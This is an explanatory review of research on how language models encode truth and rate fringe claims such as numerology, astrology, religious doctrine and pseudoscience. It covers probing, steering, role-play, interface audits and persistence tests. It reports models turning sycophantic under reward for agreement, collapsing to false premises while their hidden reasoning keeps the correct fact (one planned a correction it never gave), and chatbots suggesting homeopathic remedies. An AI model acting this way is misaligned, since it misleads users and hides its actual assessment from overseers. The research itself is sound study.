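*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model trained to predict text may develop a truth signal because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then better predict the next statement.

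They tested this with simplified training data in which each example states two facts, such as where two people were born. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are chosen at random. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and there are 512 possible answers. A model that ignores the first fact can give the correct second answer a probability of only about 50%. A model that checks the first fact against its memory can give the correct answer nearly 100% after a correct fact, and about 0.2% after a wrong one. When there are many possible answers, the average saving is

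H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even the smaller saving was enough. With 99% of the examples correct, a small model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and a readable truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The model worked it out by comparing the answer it remembered with the one in the text.

The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of "certainly false" events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels describe how an article presents an event, so a true sentence such as "The minister did not resign" can contain a "certainly false" event. A test on Llama-3-8B supports the account more directly. The model was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual sentence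 correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model towards "true" raised the probability of the correct completion again.

Unlike the errors in the simplified data, the false claims in fringe texts aren't random. Suppose one group of sources always gives the correct answer and another always gives the same doctrine. A model that doesn't track the source has to split its probability between the two answers, which adds H(ρ) bits of loss compared with a model that does. This reduction in loss is as large as with random errors, so training favors tracking the source just as much. But the model is now tracking the kind of source, and at ρ = 0.5 nothing in the data indicates which kind is right. This is an inference that Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test, though it fits Krestnikov's finding that models showed no preference for truth when errors followed one consistent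 rule.

Many doctrines, such as the age at which Thought Adjusters arrive, have no rival answer. In the simplified data, the "true" answer is the most frequent one, so the figure in *The Urantia Book* would count as true. The book's accurate passages make its false claims harder to recognise, because they weaken the link between one false statement and the next. Here too, pseudo-physics should be easier to recognise as false, because it often conflicts with values the model has memorised.

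### Truth within a story

Fiction is the nearest well-studied stand-in for truth within a tradition. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of statement:

| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
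| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

On Llama 3.3, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and worked well on the other four. A probe trained on facts about the world can therefore separate true statements about Frodo from false ones, even though Frodo is fictional. If the model represents doctrine as it does fiction, the same probe would rank "7 stands for introspection" above "7 stands for recklessness".

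This doesn't show that the model confuses fiction with reality, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a test set, and the transfer test doesn't compare real truths with fictional ones. Suppose real truths score 10, fictional truths 6, fictional falsehoods 4 and real falsehoods 0. The probe would separate truths from falsehoods perfectly in both sets, and its scores would also distinguish real truths from fictional ones.

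Another experiment by Ying and colleagues suggests that the activations do contain information specific to fiction. They found a direction that separated true from false statements of every kind, removed it from the activations, and repeated the search. After removing the shared directions, they could still find ones that identified fictional truths but performed close to chance on everything else. A tradition might also have its own direction, but the experiment included no religious or esoteric doctrine. Fiction is also an imperfect comparison, because many numerologists believe what they write, while Tolkien's readers don't claim that Frodo existed.

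The general signal has two weaknesses as a guide to what a model believes. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement mostly failed (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A separate comparison, without the ethical statements, suggests that post-training contributes to this. Those probes reached 0.74 on such answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the finished assistants. If an assistant agrees with a believer in numerology, a probe trained on ordinary facts may therefore not reveal whether the model represents the claim as false. (A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including these answers, did work.)

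Ying and colleagues also steered a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the general direction reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones influence what the model writes.

A direct test would need to vary truth and doctrine separately. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factual correctness from faithfulness to a supplied text, even a false one. *The Urantia Book* would suit such a test because it contains both accurate science and unsupported doctrine. A researcher could add true and false statements that aren't in the book, then train one probe to detect truth and another to detect whether a claim is in the book. If the truth probe scored the book's accurate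 statements higher than its false ones, and the other probe scored them alike, the model would be representing the two properties separately.

### Outdated beliefs and role-play

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a similar design in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

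On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After Llama 3.3 was fine-tuned to play a character, falsehoods the character would have believed averaged 0.43, while true statements the character would also have accepted averaged 0.86. The fine-tuning had raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model played the character convincingly. A more intensive form of character training raised it by 0.12. So the model could speak as someone who believed in the aether while its activations still distinguished that belief from true statements.

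The small increase also implies that the outdated beliefs scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, well above ordinary falsehoods. They may have scored higher because they are more plausible or more common in training text. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track a statement's coherence or likelihood instead of belief. If the result carries over to popular doctrines, they would also score between plain falsehoods and facts, and part of that score might reflect only how often people repeat them.

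A long conversation can have a much stronger effect, and one experiment found this with fringe material. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a role-play to Gemma as if Gemma had written the assistant's part, in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. This time they had also trained the probe on opposite-day examples, so that it no longer just followed the expected answer. The probe's scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but on questions about the role-play's topic, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones.

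The same thing happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, but the effect was much weaker when the prompt contained a story clearly presented as science fiction. How the prompt frames a fringe claim may therefore affect the model's internal states as well as its answers. It is unclear why the chakra conversation had so much more effect than playing Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the test statements in the assistant's own turn, so the position of the statements probably doesn't explain it. The conversation's gradual build-up might explain it, since the replayed assistant had already made the claims several times.

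### Familiar and unfamiliar inventions

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied how treating made-up statements as true affects a model's real beliefs. They tested 21 open models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some of the made-up statements came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used words invented for the experiment, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

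They put 100 such statements in a prompt and then asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the percentage of previously accepted true statements that a model no longer called true (median across models).

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words that resemble real ones | 51 | 49 |
| Invented words that resemble fictional names | 53 | 67 |
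| Statements from fiction | 27 | 34 |
| Only those that are true in the story | 17 | 29 |

Unfamiliar made-up material disrupted the models' beliefs about twice as much as familiar fiction did. The difference was smaller for medicines. These figures may overstate the loss of belief, because the answer "neither" also counted as withdrawing a belief. After a hundred lines about places that don't exist, a model may predict that the next place doesn't exist either.

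In a second version of the test, Dies and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and retrained a probe with the made-up statements labelled as true. The retrained probe rejected fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted, fewer than 4% of those about medicines and fewer than 8% of those about words. Known facts therefore remained recognisable in the activations, even when the probe was trained to group made-up statements with them. The unfamiliar statements again often had at least as large an effect as the familiar ones, but the differences were too small to support much of a conclusion.

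Whether well-known doctrine behaves like familiar fiction is untested. The study included no disputed claims, though its researchers suggest adding them as a possible extension. If familiarity is what matters, a page of popular numerology should disturb a model's other judgements less than a page from an obscure channelled text full of coined terms. But fiction may also disturb those judgements less because nearly everyone who writes about it treats it as fiction, which is not true of doctrine. Comparing popular numerology, a little-known channelled text and a newly invented tradition, all worded alike, could help separate these explanations.

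A follow-up, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaces the count of withdrawn beliefs with a score for each belief:

stability of P = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here x ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability among the statements that a probe classifies as believed. The researchers estimated Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". In 12 models, a belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers then paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The model's confidence in the less stable belief shifted more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly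 above zero in only 11. A low credence in a fringe claim might be stable or unstable, and the probability alone wouldn't show which. The follow-up used invented words but no fiction, so it doesn't answer the question about doctrine.

### Agreement and approval

Models may also mix up whether a claim is true with whether it is good. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found that the main direction of variation in its activations closely followed its decision to support or oppose. Its activations varied along nearly the same scale when it judged whether simple statements about alphabetical order were right (a correlation of 0.995) and whether words were positive or negative (0.964).

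Lu and colleagues found that the support direction partly overlaps with the directions for truth (similarity 0.64) and positive words (0.56). It also tracks what the model agrees with more closely than what is true. In seven of the eight models tested, it predicted the model's own answers about the alphabet better than it predicted the correct answers.

Lu and colleagues then steered the models along this direction while asking them to "critically evaluate" 30 statements. One was that the number 8 or other lucky numbers bring wealth and prosperity, so this is a rare test of how models treat numerology itself. The table shows each model's conclusion.

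| Model | Without steering | With the strongest steering towards support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No scientific evidence | Empirical evidence supports it |
| Mistral-7B | A cultural superstition | Accurate, because culture and numerology support it |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lacks empirical support | Culturally significant but lacks evidence |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No empirical evidence | Not inherently, but 8 is a catalyst for success |
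| Gemma-2-9B | Unfounded | 8 brings wealth because of cultural associations |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Unsupported | 8 brings wealth, as culture shows |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No scientific basis | 8 brings wealth, for psychological and cultural reasons |
| Qwen2.5-72B | A cultural superstition | 8 brings wealth, according to culture and evidence |

Six of the eight models ended up endorsing the claim that the number 8 brings wealth, and most supported it with a tradition they had previously only described. Without steering, several explained that the Chinese word for 8 sounds like a word for prosperity, and added that this proves nothing. With moderate steering, Qwen2.5-14B called the claim true "within the context of cultural beliefs and practices" but scientifically unsupported. With stronger steering, it cited the same tradition as a reason to believe that 8 does bring wealth.

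Steering didn't always change the reasoning along with the conclusion. Mistral wrote that no empirical evidence supports the claim and then called it accurate. The largest Qwen model did change its reasoning, citing people and businesses that had prospered after adopting the number. Steered towards opposition, Llama misreported the tradition itself, writing that 8 is unlucky in Chinese culture because it sounds like the word for death, which is true of 4. Over all 30 statements, Qwen2.5-14B's reasoning was both factually correct and consistent with its conclusion in 67% of cases under the strongest steering towards opposition, but in only 37% under the strongest steering towards support.

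The lucky-number answers are single examples at each strength, and ordinary users don't steer activations. They show how easily an artificial push towards agreement can turn "true in the tradition" into "true", but not how often this happens in normal use. If a model's representations of approval and assent overlap, it might also accept pleasant doctrines, such as a fragment of God living in every person, more readily than gloomy ones. A researcher could test this without steering by asking the model how probable matched claims about lucky and unlucky numbers are.

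## How credible do deployed models say fringe claims are?

Few researchers since 2025 have asked an assistant how much credence it gives astrology, though this is the simplest way to find out. Their results suggest that models usually doubt fringe claims, but the ratings can change with the named speaker, the wording and the interface used to ask the question. None of the studies in this section asked models to rate numerology, a named channelled text or a home-made theory of physics.

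### Astrology, crystals and ghosts

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues asked three small open models from 2024 whether 13 supernatural or disputed things are real. Each model answered each question 100 times on a scale from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 3 ("definitely does exist"). The researchers then repeated the questions while steering the models towards saying that they are conscious. The table gives averages over the three models for eight of the items.

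| Item | Unmodified models | Steered models |
|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| Astrology | 1.11 | 2.15 |
| Crystal healing | 1.13 | 2.12 |
| Telepathy | 1.23 | 2.09 |
| Ghosts | 1.23 | 2.06 |
| Communicating with the dead | 1.27 | 2.07 |
| Reiki (healing with "energy" from the hands) | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| Hypnotism | 1.82 | 2.11 |

Without steering, the typical answer on astrology was "probably does not exist", but models differed widely. Over all 13 items, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.78 and Llama-3-8B averaged 1.73, which is on the believing side of the midpoint.

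The wording makes these numbers hard to interpret. A model asked whether astrology or reiki is "real" could answer yes because people practise it, without endorsing its claims. Vampires don't have this ambiguity, yet they scored 0.84, when a well-calibrated answer would be close to 0. These models may use "probably does not exist" as their ordinary way of saying no.

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses spiritual beliefs and that steering restores them. But after steering, all 13 averages were between 2.05 and 2.16, wherever they had started. This looks more like a general push towards the answer "probably does exist" than the return of particular beliefs. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan of Stanford University tried the same kind of steering on two other models. In one, steering raised the model's ratings of its own feelings by 3.5 points out of 9,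 and its ratings of plainly false claims, such as that it holds a passport, by 3.4.

A different intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Kim and colleagues removed the direction in the models' activations that leads them to refuse harmful requests, and the average rating across the 13 items rose from 1.20 to 1.63. Post-training may therefore have lowered these ratings, but removing the direction could also have made the models less likely to say no in general.

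For newer models, the evidence is less direct. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two psychological surveys to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One question asked how people can effectively change the world and offered "prayer, ritual, magic, or appeal to supernatural forces" as one of several answers. This was among the five points on which the models disagreed most. But a model could choose that answer because prayer comforts people, without accepting that prayer brings supernatural help.

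One scale in the other survey measured how far a respondent sees the world as alive and purposeful, with statements such as "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose." The eight models scored below the human average, and the gap was larger than on any of the survey's other scales. A pretrained Llama model scored within the human range, while its post-trained version scored significantly lower. This again suggests that post-training makes models more sceptical, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

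Some tests include fringe claims without reporting a separate score for them. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements from a book of popular myths and asked whether each was true. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of them, compared with 63% for junior psychology students and 51% for senior ones. The statements cover extrasensory perception, out-of-body experiences, the effects of the full moon and reading personality from handwriting, but most of the others concern ordinary psychology. A few are debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people. The lowest score, 8%, represents four accepted statements, which may or may not include a paranormal one.

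Like the BaZi benchmarks, *Nunchi-Bench* (Lee, 2025) measures only reporting. It tests whether models know Korean superstitions, such as the belief that writing a name in red ink brings death, and can apply that knowledge in everyday situations.

### Religious and scientific claims

Guan's paper is the most detailed study of how models rate spiritual claims. It covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. When the models answered as themselves, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was between 2.10 and 3.38 for religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for scientific ones.

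In a separate test, the models rated the probability of statements from 0 to 100. Six religious statements, such as "God answers prayer" and "There is a heaven", averaged between 27 and 45, depending on the model. Six scientific statements averaged between 77 and 89. Guan calls the models' credence in religious beliefs very low, but a probability of about a third indicates doubt rather than dismissal. The scientific averages may be below 90 partly because some statements were loosely worded, such as the claims that the big bang "caused" the universe and that most cells in a human body are bacterial.

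As with the Thought Adjuster, nobody can check whether these probabilities are well calibrated. But they show that the models don't treat everything outside science as equally improbable. As described below, the same models gave the actions of spirits in an invented village probabilities of between 0 and 7 out of 100. The difference could reflect the social standing of large religions, or it could arise because each village event had an obvious natural explanation.

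### The same words from a physicist and a spiritual leader

People tend to find an obscure statement more credible when it comes from a scientist. Guan tested whether models do the same, using an earlier experiment with 10,195 people in 24 countries. The participants had rated, from 1 to 7, the credibility of meaningless New-Age statements, such as one inviting people to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Some statements were attributed to a particle physicist and others to a spiritual leader. Guan used the answers of 301 participants, who gave the physicist's statements an average of 4.34 and the spiritual leader's 3.69.

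The six models rated the same statements under two conditions. In one, the prompt described a participant's country and religious views, and the model answered as that person. In the other, the model answered as itself. The spiritual leader received the higher rating in ten of the twelve combinations of model and condition, and the ratings were practically equal in the other two.

Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics. The sentence about the cosmos became an invitation to "measure the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry", which means just as little. This time the scientist received the higher rating in ten of the twelve combinations. The table shows the scientist's average rating minus the spiritual leader's when the models answered as themselves.

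| Model | New-Age wording | Physics wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.02 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.92 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.09 | +1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −4.60 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.92 | −0.46 |

Most of the reversal came from lower ratings for the spiritual leader, which fell by 0.40 to 4.60 points. The scientist's ratings never rose by more than 0.89 points.

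One could argue that the models' ratings rightly separate subjects, since physicists and spiritual leaders have no special knowledge of each other's fields. On this view, people defer too much to scientists on questions outside their expertise, and the ratings avoid this mistake.

But the statements are empty, so neither speaker can be an expert on them, and a careful reader would rate them all low. Qwen and Llama always gave the New-Age statements the minimum rating of 1 when they were attributed to the physicist, but rated the same words between 4 and 7 when they were attributed to the spiritual leader. At least for these two models, the rating seems to depend on whether the speaker fits the style. The ratings may even reflect a reading of "credible" as "something such a person could plausibly have said". Asking the models separately whether the statement is true and whether the person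 is likely to have said it would help settle this.

The experiment used only two statements for each wording, so other statements could give different results. There are no human ratings of the physics versions. When the models answered as themselves, the 301 trials for each wording repeated the same four prompts, and the repetition added little information. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) had already found that language models rated pseudo-profound statements as more profound than people did, but it didn't address the effect of the speaker.

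If the result extends to esoteric texts, a model would probably rate a channelled message as more credible under a medium's name than under a physicist's. A physicist's name would probably raise the rating of pseudo-physics, and a spiritual teacher's name would probably lower it. To measure how credible a model rates the claim itself, an evaluator should therefore leave out the author or test several.

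### "It's a mystery"

Numerologists can't explain how a number would affect a person's character. Guan's second experiment tested whether lacking such an explanation lowers confidence in a belief. It used religious and scientific beliefs from an earlier study of 1,004 people, who held them without knowing the mechanism behind them. The participants imagined asking a trusted expert who shared the belief how it works, and the expert replied either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery." The six models answered the same questions while playing the participants. The table shows the average change in confidence on a 1-to-7 scale, with the range across the models.

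| Belief and reply | People | Models playing those people |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, "It's unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious, "It's a mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific, "It's unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific, "It's a mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

"Mystery" barely reduced the models' confidence in religious beliefs but clearly reduced their confidence in scientific ones, whereas people lost confidence in both. In the three models that Guan checked, asking the question again without an expert changed the answer by at most 0.13 points, so repetition doesn't explain the drops.

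There is a reasonable argument for treating the two subjects differently. A reply is evidence against a belief only if that reply is more likely when the belief is false. Many religions teach that God's ways are beyond understanding, so a believer expects to hear "mystery" whether or not the doctrine is true. In science, researchers have usually found the mechanisms behind well-established effects, so a missing mechanism is a reason for doubt.

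This argument does not easily explain why the two replies had different effects within religion. Both mean that the expert has no explanation, yet "unknown" tended to reduce the models' religious confidence more. This may be because "mystery" is a familiar and respectable word in religious writing. If so, describing the gaps in a fringe text as sacred mysteries could reduce its credibility less than admitting that nobody knows.

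These figures describe how models portray believers. When the models answered as themselves, the difference between subjects was smaller, but their confidence also started lower and had less room to fall. Depending on the model, between 14% and 77% of the religious ratings were already at 1 or 2 before the expert replied.

### A forecaster and the spirits

Guan's third experiment replaced scientists and spiritual leaders with Oren and Teo, two men who forecast the state of the river each week in an invented village called Harrow. The prompt included a log in which one man was right in 18 of the past 20 weeks and the other in 10. It then described a local event and gave one explanation for it, taken from one of eight pairs. In one pair, either a summer fever started in the goat pens or the spirits of the burial ground sent it. The better forecaster, the worse one or nobody endorsed the explanation,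 and the model gave the probability that it was true, from 0 to 100.

The effect of the record is the difference

D = credence when the better forecaster endorses the claim − credence when the worse one does

The models clearly used the log when judging new forecasts about the river, with differences of 15.5 to 41.1 points. Results for the causes of events in the village depended on the kind of cause. The last three columns show a version whose prompt told the model that it had always lived in Harrow and that everyone there knows spirits exist.

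| Model | Spirit claim nobody endorses | D, natural cause | D, spirit | Spirit claim nobody endorses (spirits exist) | D, natural cause (spirits exist) | D, spirit (spirits exist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 45.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
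| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In the ordinary version, five of the six models gave much more weight to claims about natural causes when they came from the forecaster with the better record, but hardly any more weight to that forecaster's claims about spirits. Llama gave the forecasters' records no weight for either kind of claim.

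Probability theory predicts part of this gap. Suppose an endorsement triples the odds of a claim. A claim at 40% then rises to 67%, a gain of 27 points, while a claim at 5% rises only to 14%, a gain of 9. A low starting credence therefore leads to smaller gains even if the model trusts the forecaster equally on both subjects. The gains for spirits were mostly even smaller than this effect predicts, and the gap remained when Guan converted the ratings to a scale that corrects for it.

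The version in which spirits exist tests more directly whether low starting credences explain the gap, because it raised them to between 26 and 63. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the record still carried far more weight for natural causes, and DeepSeek showed the same pattern more weakly. The gap disappeared in Qwen, so Qwen's near-zero starting point probably explains its original result.

Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. The log stayed the same, but in some prompts the forecaster said he read a marked post in the water, and in others that a river spirit showed him what would happen. Crediting the spirit reduced his influence on the models' judgments about natural causes by roughly 5 to 18 points. In the ordinary version, it gave him almost no extra influence on their judgments about spirits. In the version where spirits exist, it raised Sonnet's D for spirit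 claims from 3.0 to 14.4. That increase is sensible, because if spirits exist, an accurate record is some evidence that the forecaster hears from one.

Sonnet's result is the study's best evidence for sound separation, since the model seems to have considered what the record was evidence of. Some other results are harder to defend. For example, the better forecaster's endorsement raised DeepSeek's credence in real religious claims, such as the existence of heaven, by 31.5 points more than the worse forecaster's did, although skill at predicting a river's behavior has no obvious bearing on whether those claims are true.

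The near-zero credence in spirits also changed easily. In the ordinary version, when the prompt merely mentioned that a forecaster credited a river spirit, DeepSeek's credence in spirit claims that nobody endorsed rose from 7.0 to 29.8, and Llama's from 0.3 to 21.2. Both models seem to have treated the remark as evidence about what kind of world the village was in.

The experiment has only eight pairs of explanations and one invented culture. In the version where spirits exist, every model except Sonnet answered each prompt only once. That version also cast the model as a lifelong villager, so some of the higher ratings could be role-play. A low rating for village spirits doesn't show how a model would rate a doctrine with millions of real adherents or a numerological claim that researchers could test.

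### The same claim through different interfaces

Users reach a model through an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions and filters. Researchers usually test models through an API, the interface for programmers. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) compared these two routes between October 2025 and February 2026. The audit used a single pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity, so it shows how unstable credibility ratings can be but not how models rate esoteric texts.

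The claim comes from Frank Salter, an ethnonationalist author. Salter starts from the accepted idea that evolution can favour helping relatives, then extends it to whole ethnic populations and presents migration as a threat to them. The researchers asked models to score the claim's reliability from 0 to 100, based only on current scientific evidence. As controls, they used a textbook statement about natural selection and the discredited claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built through exercise.

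The models rated the controls almost perfectly, giving 95 to 100 to the first and 0 to 5 to the second. On Salter's claim, the averages in November 2025 ranged from 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to about 75 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Accuracy on easy cases is therefore a poor guide to how a model will rate a claim that mixes accepted science with an unsupported conclusion. The mixture may cause some of the spread. A model might average its confidence in the parts, although the whole claim can't be more probable than its least probable part.

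The same model could also give very different scores depending on the date and the interface.

| Model | Date | Average through the API | Average on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4 | 8 to 11 November 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 23 to 24 November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14 to 15 February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |
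| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 to 15 February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 to 15 February 2026 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

In the first test, individual scores from Grok 4's website ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later, they were all between 70 and 75, while the API average hadn't changed. Between the two tests, Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's standing instructions, but xAI published no documentation of it. The update is a plausible cause of the shift, though the audit can't confirm it.

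In February, 13 of the 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42, so the average of 5.5 doesn't reflect a settled low opinion either. After answering 40, the model added a 0. The versions of Grok that reason before answering gave moderate scores on the website and never 0.

Refusals varied in the same way. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the claim in all 15 attempts on the website, saying that a number would lend it scientific credibility. Through the API, it gave the claim a score of 25 every time. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 attempts through the API in November, even though Scarso and colleagues had set the temperature to 0, which should make answers nearly repeatable. The later versions they tested didn't refuse.

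Chatbots show some sign of similar instability with homeopathy, a system of medicine that treats patients with substances thought to cause symptoms like theirs, usually in extreme dilution. Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues, who work for a foundation that runs a homeopathy clinic, tested four free chatbots in *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026). Between May and August 2025, they gave the chatbots notes on 100 of the clinic's patients and asked for help finding a remedy. On average, a chatbot's suggestions included the practitioner's first choice in 36.5% of cases. Repeating a question on the same chatbot sometimes produced a different remedy.

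The researchers never asked the chatbots whether homeopathy works, so a chatbot's agreement with a practitioner doesn't measure its credence in homeopathy. But suggesting a remedy for a patient's symptoms is closer to endorsement than explaining what homeopaths teach, because the user may take the remedy instead of seeing a doctor. The chatbots often added medical disclaimers, though whether they did depended more on the chatbot than on how serious the complaint was.

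The four chatbots refused to suggest a remedy only 17 times. One chatbot made ten of these refusals, mostly on 17–18 June and 12–13 August, and the other three refused only on 12 August. Four companies are unlikely to have changed their rules on the same day, so the cases the researchers entered that day may explain part of the cluster. The cases can't explain all of it, because one chatbot refused a case on 12 August that it had answered on 8 August. When asked why, it replied that it was following stricter medical guidelines.

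## Does a model's scepticism hold when the user or the task assumes the claim?

Models usually rate fringe claims as doubtful when a researcher asks how credible they are, but few users ask that. A user is more likely to mention that seven is their number and ask for career advice, or to ask for help writing up a theory of gravity. When a request assumes a claim in this way, a model can rate the claim as false and still answer as if it were true. The evidence comes from simulated arguments, chat logs of people who came to believe in invented theories, and research agents that had to write papers defending pseudoscience.

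### Why a model agrees with claims it doubts

When a model builds on a false claim, it becomes a problem if users believe the claim and take the model's help as confirmation. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, arises because developers reward the answers that users rate highly during post-training, and users tend to like agreement.

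Suppose that 70% of the people who rate answers about numerology believe in it. Believers and sceptics alike approve of an answer that matches their view 80% of the time. Believers approve of a correction 40% of the time, and sceptics approve of a confirmation 20% of the time. The model can then earn these approval rates:

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Always corrects the claim | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52% |
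| Always confirms the claim | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% |
| Agrees with whatever the user seems to think | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't include the model's credence. Training could therefore make a model more agreeable about numerology without making it more convinced. The best strategy also depends on working out what the user thinks, which believers often reveal in the question. Fact-checking by raters or automatic checks would change the result, but no automatic check exists for what the number 7 means in numerology.

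### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models hold out against a user who is sure of something false. Each of 100 conversations began with a question that contained an ordinary false premise, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, making a new argument each turn and never giving way. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model asserted the premise in its own voice as a general truth, which the researchers call a collapse.

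The last two columns, calculated from the published totals, give the average chance that a model would collapse on the next turn if it had not already done so.

| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Risk per turn, turns 2–5 | Risk per turn, turns 6–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 6% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 14% | 9% |
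| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 15% | 13% |

The totals could only rise, because a collapse ended the conversation. The risk of collapse per turn fell in all four models, so although a longer argument gave the user more chances to succeed, the totals don't show that it made the models more likely to collapse on a given turn. But the weakest cases collapsed first, so the risk on any particular premise may still have grown. The totals also include two to eight conversations per model in which the model's first answer already lacked the correct fact.

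When models gave in, the reasoning they wrote before replying often contained the correct fact. This was true of 83% of collapses by DeepSeek and Gemini and 50% of those by Claude Sonnet 5. The figures for Gemini and Claude cover only replies with written-out reasoning. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not contain one.

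Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user made one, compared with 20.0% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. Adaptive objections were also more effective than prewritten ones. By turn 5, DeepSeek's position had collapsed in 50% of the adaptive conversations and 20% of the prewritten ones.

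The same models were more resistant when the premise was an ethnic or social stereotype, with collapse rates of 20 to 62% by turn 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. If so, models may be easy to persuade of numerological claims, because a claim such as "sevens are introspective" isn't offensive. The experiment included no esoteric claims, and few real users argue as relentlessly as the simulated one.

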